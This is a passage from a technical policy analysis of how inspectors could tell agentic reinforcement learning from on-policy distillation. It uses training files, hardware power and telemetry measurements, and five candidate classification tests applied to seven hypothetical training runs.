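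Other developers state more clearly that their final stage uses no rewards. *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists into one student and switched off the environment's grading so that no test result could enter the loss. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) used twelve specialists, and the gap between student and teacher was the entire training objective. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model intended for engineering agents, learned from four teachers that scored its interactions using forward KL.

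Multi-teacher recipes do not always involve agents. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) lists four teachers trained with reinforcement learning, in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, but none for agent tasks. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the student is an agent for long tasks, but its teachers could come from either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

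*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to using an explicit reward without running a checker. The teacher's score is a specialist's log probability minus the log probability from the same model before specialist training. When that training used rewards, this difference is the implied reward that Yang, Liu and colleagues scaled up in their experiments.

The developers' labels don't help much in classifying these runs. Xiaomi calls its distillation stage reinforcement learning, and *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) uses a "Monte Carlo RL formulation". The Solar Open 2 developers compare nearly the same procedure to interactive imitation and cite the original DAgger paper. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) differentiates the gap between student and teacher directly instead of using a policy gradient, though the specialists may have learned through reinforcement learning.

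## What an inspector could see, and which tests would sort the cases

Developers give nearly identical methods different names, so an inspector would need evidence of what the training program did. Governments have little experience of collecting such evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and concludes that none has an independent technical way to check even the amount of compute a developer reports.

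### Evidence in the training files

Suppose an inspector has full access to two runs in the code sandbox. One student trained on test results with GRPO, and the other trained on a teacher's scores for the tokens that student sampled. The table compares what the inspector would find in each run. It is original analysis based on how the methods work, not on an actual inspection.

| Evidence | Trained on test results | Trained on a teacher's scores |
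|---|---|---|
| Training code | Samples attempts, computes advantages, makes a policy-gradient update | Often the same functions |
| Configuration | Names a reward function | Names a teacher, and perhaps a reward weight |
| Logged advantages | Usually one value for a whole attempt | A different value for each token |
| Second model | Often a copy of the student from before training | Usually a stronger or specialist model |
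| Queries to the second model | Student's text in, probabilities out | The same, sometimes with an answer or hint in the prompt |
| Sandbox server log | The student's commands and a final grading run | The student's commands |
| Saved rollouts | Text, tool output, probabilities and a score | Text, tool output and probabilities |

The training code is weak evidence by itself, because a one-line change can turn one kind of run into the other. The inspector needs the exact version of the code that ran and all its settings, including defaults such as the task-reward loss that verl adds.

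Logged advantages are more useful if the developer saved one for every token. The inspector can recompute the teacher's scores by running a saved transcript through the teacher, then subtract them from the logged advantages. Suppose the log for the failed sandbox attempt has −0.24 for opening the right file and −3.58 for the padding edit. Subtracting the teacher's scores of +0.34 and −3.0 leaves −0.58 in both cases. GRPO gives a failed attempt the same value when two out of eight attempts pass, so the update almost certainly included a task reward.

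This check doesn't always work. If all eight attempts fail, the remainder is zero even though the program uses rewards, so the inspector has to pick tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. Some programs also limit or reweight the teacher's scores, and the inspector would have to do the same. A program that matches the teacher's full probabilities may have no advantages to log.

Reward training often uses a second model to limit the student's drift, so finding one doesn't prove distillation. The inspector can check whether its weights match the student's starting weights, which would suggest an ordinary drift penalty. But they also match in some kinds of self-distillation, where only the prompts show that the teacher had read the correct patch.

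The clearest difference appears on the sandbox server. When training uses rewards, the training program starts a final test run after the student has stopped. The inspector has to distinguish this run from tests the student ran itself and from tests the developer used only to track progress. Even a genuine grading run doesn't establish that the score affected the student.

Saved rollouts look much the same in both runs, apart from the score. They can help show which model wrote the text, because the inspector can recompute the saved probabilities with each of the student's checkpoints. A match isn't proof, since a model can also assign probabilities to text it didn't write. Commands in the server log with matching times would strengthen the evidence.

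Repeating part of the training would probably be the best check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a registry of their chips' activities, so that a verifier can re-run some of the declared work. In a distillation run, the inspector could take the student from just before an update, repeat the update with the saved rollouts and declared teacher scores, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. An undeclared task reward would usually produce a different student, though the inspector would have to allow for small numerical differences between machines. The developer would need to have kept the checkpoints, rollouts and teacher scores, and both sides would need to trust the data centre that repeats the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

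They also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective. An engineer who worked on the run would probably know whether it used a task reward, which could save the inspector much of this work.

### What hardware measurements can separate

Several studies from 2026 test how much an inspector could learn from the chips' physical behaviour without reading any code or data. They mostly try to distinguish training from *inference*, which means running a model without changing it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would need that distinction first, because it restricts new training but lets people keep using existing models.

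A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes its input. In the backward pass, the program works out how each parameter should change, and in the optimizer update it makes those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors already built into Nvidia chips to record nine quantities, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second over about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows that contained no training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training, that rate would mean about 300 false alarms every half-minute, so an inspector would need to combine many readings before acting.

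An inspector may not trust sensors that the developer's software can read and alter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, which causes a brief drop in power.

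Both studies also tested deliberately disguised runs. Detection stayed high for most of them but fell below 50% in the hardest cases before Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the optimizer update.

Neither study tried to separate one kind of post-training from another. The training runs that Rahman and Tajdari describe include ordinary supervised training, fine-tuning and training spread over many chips. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters, and fine-tuning that combines several batches into one update. None of these is reinforcement learning or distillation. The feature that made training easiest to recognise would not help much to tell behaviour cloning, reward training and teacher scoring apart, because all three need optimizer updates.

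Measurements of a whole building are even less specific. When many chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a method for tracking this cycle detected at least 96% of training runs in simulated five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The detector responds to the cycle rather than to training itself, so it could also be triggered by permitted fine-tuning or by inference that repeats regularly, such as a large batch of model evaluations.

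A power meter is also a poor guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that, in the worst case, a meter can't rule out hidden computation exceeding the machine's declared capacity.

Another approach is to learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one chip's supply current while the chip was idle and while it ran a small language model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of undeclared training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But an alarm only means that the work doesn't resemble what was declared. The monitor also raised alarms during work unrelated to AI and during a run that computed updates but discarded them all.

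In principle, a developer could declare an on-policy distillation run and let the inspector record it. The inspector would then have to detect any switch to reward training. No published study seems to have tested this or used hardware measurements to tell any two kinds of post-training apart.

Some kinds of training do differ in how they use chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured 272 to 361 watts per chip during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the chips that generated text used about 600 watts, while the chips that updated the model used only 130 to 220 because they spent much of their time waiting for new rollouts. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating rollouts took 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model.

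These differences might help an inspector tell training on fixed text from training on the student's own rollouts. They are less likely to help distinguish training on rewards from training on teacher scores, because both generate text and then train on it. The scoring step isn't unique to distillation either. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a short stage in ordinary reward training in which a model computes the probability of each token the student wrote.

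A large teacher would make this stage longer. By Thinking Machines' count, the teacher's scoring took about half the computation in its mathematics run. But a large reward model, which reads an attempt and gives it a score, could look much the same. When the reward comes from a software test, the test can run on ordinary processors that these measurements don't cover. An inspector could therefore tell from hardware evidence that training took place, and perhaps that the student generated text, but would still need the developer's files to find out where the scores came from.

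### Five tests and seven cases

Even an inspector with complete evidence needs a rule for what counts as agentic reinforcement learning. The rule could ask any of these questions:

1. Did the training program compute a task reward for the student's attempts?
2. Did it update the student with a policy gradient?
3. Did the student's actions change what an environment showed it during training?
4. Did the teacher train on rewards, or read information about outcomes?
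5. Can the finished model carry out a wide range of tasks on its own?

To compare them, consider seven runs:

- **Lane keeping with DAgger.** The student steers a simulated car, and a person supplies the correct steering.
- **Distilled summarisation.** A language model writes summaries, and a modern chat model trained partly on rewards acts as its teacher.
- **Sandbox distillation.** The student fixes software in a live sandbox, and a reward-trained teacher scores it.
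- **Replayed prefixes.** The student writes single actions in response to a reward-trained teacher's recorded histories of using tools.
- **Self-distillation with an answer.** The student solves mathematics problems, and a copy of it that has read the solutions acts as the teacher.
- **Teacher-free negative advantages.** The student solves mathematics problems, and the program penalises its least probable tokens.
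- **Fine-tuning on successes.** The student works in the sandbox, and the program fine-tunes it only on attempts that passed the tests.

To say that a test wrongly catches or misses a run, we need a standard for which runs should count. Suppose the aim is to cover any run that trains a general-purpose model to do tasks with tools, using feedback on actions the student chose itself. Sandbox distillation, replayed prefixes and fine-tuning on successes should then count, and the other four shouldn't. This standard is broader than the strict definition of agentic reinforcement learning, which requires a task reward and would cover at most fine-tuning on successes. The standard and the verdicts in the table are original analysis, not findings from the literature.

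| Run | Task reward | Policy gradient | Actions change what it sees | Teacher had outcomes | Autonomous skill | Should count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping with DAgger | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distilled summarisation | No | Depends on code | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Sandbox distillation | No | Depends on code | Yes | Yes | Probably | **Yes** |
| Replayed prefixes | No | Depends on code | No | Yes | Possibly | **Yes** |
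| Self-distillation with an answer | No | Depends on code | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Teacher-free negative advantages | No | Yes | No | No teacher | Unlikely | No |
| Fine-tuning on successes | Yes | No | Yes | No teacher | Possibly | **Yes** |

### Task rewards

Looking for a task reward catches fine-tuning on successes but misses sandbox distillation and replayed prefixes. It doesn't wrongly catch any of the seven, as long as the rule excludes scores used only to track or choose students. The lane-keeping simulator might count crashes so that the developer can follow the student's progress. DAgger also ends by keeping the student that did best in validation, which a developer might well measure in crashes. A rule that covered any computed score would catch the lane-keeping run, even though no score changed a student's parameters.

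The rule also needs to specify whose attempts the program scored. Developers who use behaviour cloning often discard demonstrations in which the teacher failed, which requires a checker even though the student hasn't attempted anything. A better test would be whether a score for the student's own attempts affected its parameters, either through the loss or by determining which attempts were used for training.

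The inspector would need the server's grading records and a way to trace where each score went. Reading the loss function isn't enough, because in fine-tuning on successes the loss is the ordinary supervised one and the reward appears only in the script that selects the data.

### Policy gradients

An inspector who has the code and settings that ran can check the type of update fairly easily, but the result isn't very informative. Four of the seven runs could be classified as either supervised or reinforcement learning, because matching the teacher's full probabilities and scoring sampled tokens can produce the same average update. Two developers could therefore train nearly identical sandbox agents and get different verdicts.

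The test also wrongly catches the teacher-free mathematics run and misses fine-tuning on successes. The second result is especially awkward, because the two kinds of update are closely related. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if attempt $y$ passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The policy gradient for the pass rate is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

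The right-hand side raises the log probability of attempts that passed and ignores those that failed, which is what fine-tuning on successes does. If the student passes 10% of the time, averaging over only the successful attempts makes the update ten times as large but doesn't change its direction. The two methods differ if the developer keeps training on the same attempts after the student has changed. But on the first update, under a rule that covers one method and exempts the other, the same step would be treated differently depending on how it was described.

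### Actions that change what the student sees

An interaction test correctly flags both live sandbox runs. It wrongly flags lane keeping, and it misses replayed prefixes because nobody executes the student's actions. Restricting the rule to general-purpose models would exclude lane keeping without changing the other results.

Each word a language model writes becomes part of what it reads next, so a literal reading of the wording would cover distilled summarisation and both mathematics runs. In the table, an environment has to return something the student didn't write, such as a test log or a search result.

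The best evidence would be server logs with commands that match the saved rollouts. An inspector could check the match without knowing anything about the loss function or the teacher's training. So the interaction test is one of the easier ones to apply, but it does not show what the student learned from its actions.

### The teacher's history

Asking about the teacher catches sandbox distillation and replayed prefixes, the two runs that the task-reward test misses. But it also catches distilled summarisation and self-distillation with an answer, and it misses fine-tuning on successes, which has no teacher.

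If any reward in a teacher's history counted, almost every student of a modern chat model would qualify, as summarisation illustrates. An inspector would also have to decide how far back to look, since a teacher may have copied a reward-trained model.

A narrower test could be whether the teacher was trained on rewards for the tasks it now teaches. That would probably exclude summarisation if the teacher's rewards came from mathematics and software. Self-distillation with an answer would still count, because the teacher is given the solution to the problem it scores.

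The evidence for this test may be the hardest to get. If the developer trained the teacher itself, the inspector could ask for the files from that earlier training run. If the teacher is a free download from another company, the developer may know no more about its training than what is in the published technical report. The inspector would also need the teacher's prompts, in case they contained answers or hints.

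### Skill in the finished model

Testing the finished model addresses the concern about autonomous agents most directly. It would probably catch sandbox distillation, and might catch replayed prefixes and fine-tuning on successes. It would not catch lane keeping, because a model that can only steer isn't general.

It is hard to attribute a finished model's abilities to a particular training run. If a developer trains a capable agent to write better summaries, the finished model will still be a capable agent, so a test of that model would count the summarisation run even though it added no autonomous skill. An inspector who tested only the finished model might also miss a run that was meant to train an agent but made it worse. In the study by Lauffer and colleagues, for example, fine-tuning on successes made the larger student worse at fixing software. Testing the model both before and after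 training would help with both problems.

The result also depends on how the inspector tests the model. Qwen3-1.7B scored far higher in mathematics with its thinking mode on, and an agent's score could similarly depend on which tools it gets and how many turns it can take. MIRI thinks that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

The inspector must also be sure of testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could help confirm that the model under evaluation has the same weights as the one training produced. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

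### Combining the tests

No single test classifies all seven runs correctly, but combining tests can cancel some of their mistakes. Under one combined rule, a run counts if the student acts in an environment and outcome information reaches the student through a task reward or the teacher. This rule includes sandbox distillation and fine-tuning on successes. It excludes lane keeping, where the teacher is a person who was not trained on a reward, as well as summarisation and both mathematics runs, where no environment responds to the student. Its only mistake is excluding replayed prefixes.

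The rule could also cover replayed prefixes if it allowed recorded tool output, as long as the student writes its own actions. It should apply only to general-purpose models, because otherwise lane keeping would count if a reward-trained driving program replaced the person. With these changes, the rule gives the intended answer for all seven runs.

The rule's success on these seven cases is less impressive than it looks, because it was designed with them in view. It would still exempt behaviour cloning of the same reward-trained teacher. But Gao and colleagues found that students learned nearly as much from recordings as from live practice. This suggests that the rule could classify two runs differently even when they produce almost equally capable agents, at least when the teacher is a copy of the student.

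The rule would also miss a sandbox run without a teacher, because no new outcome information would reach the student. It isn't clear whether such a run would produce a better agent.
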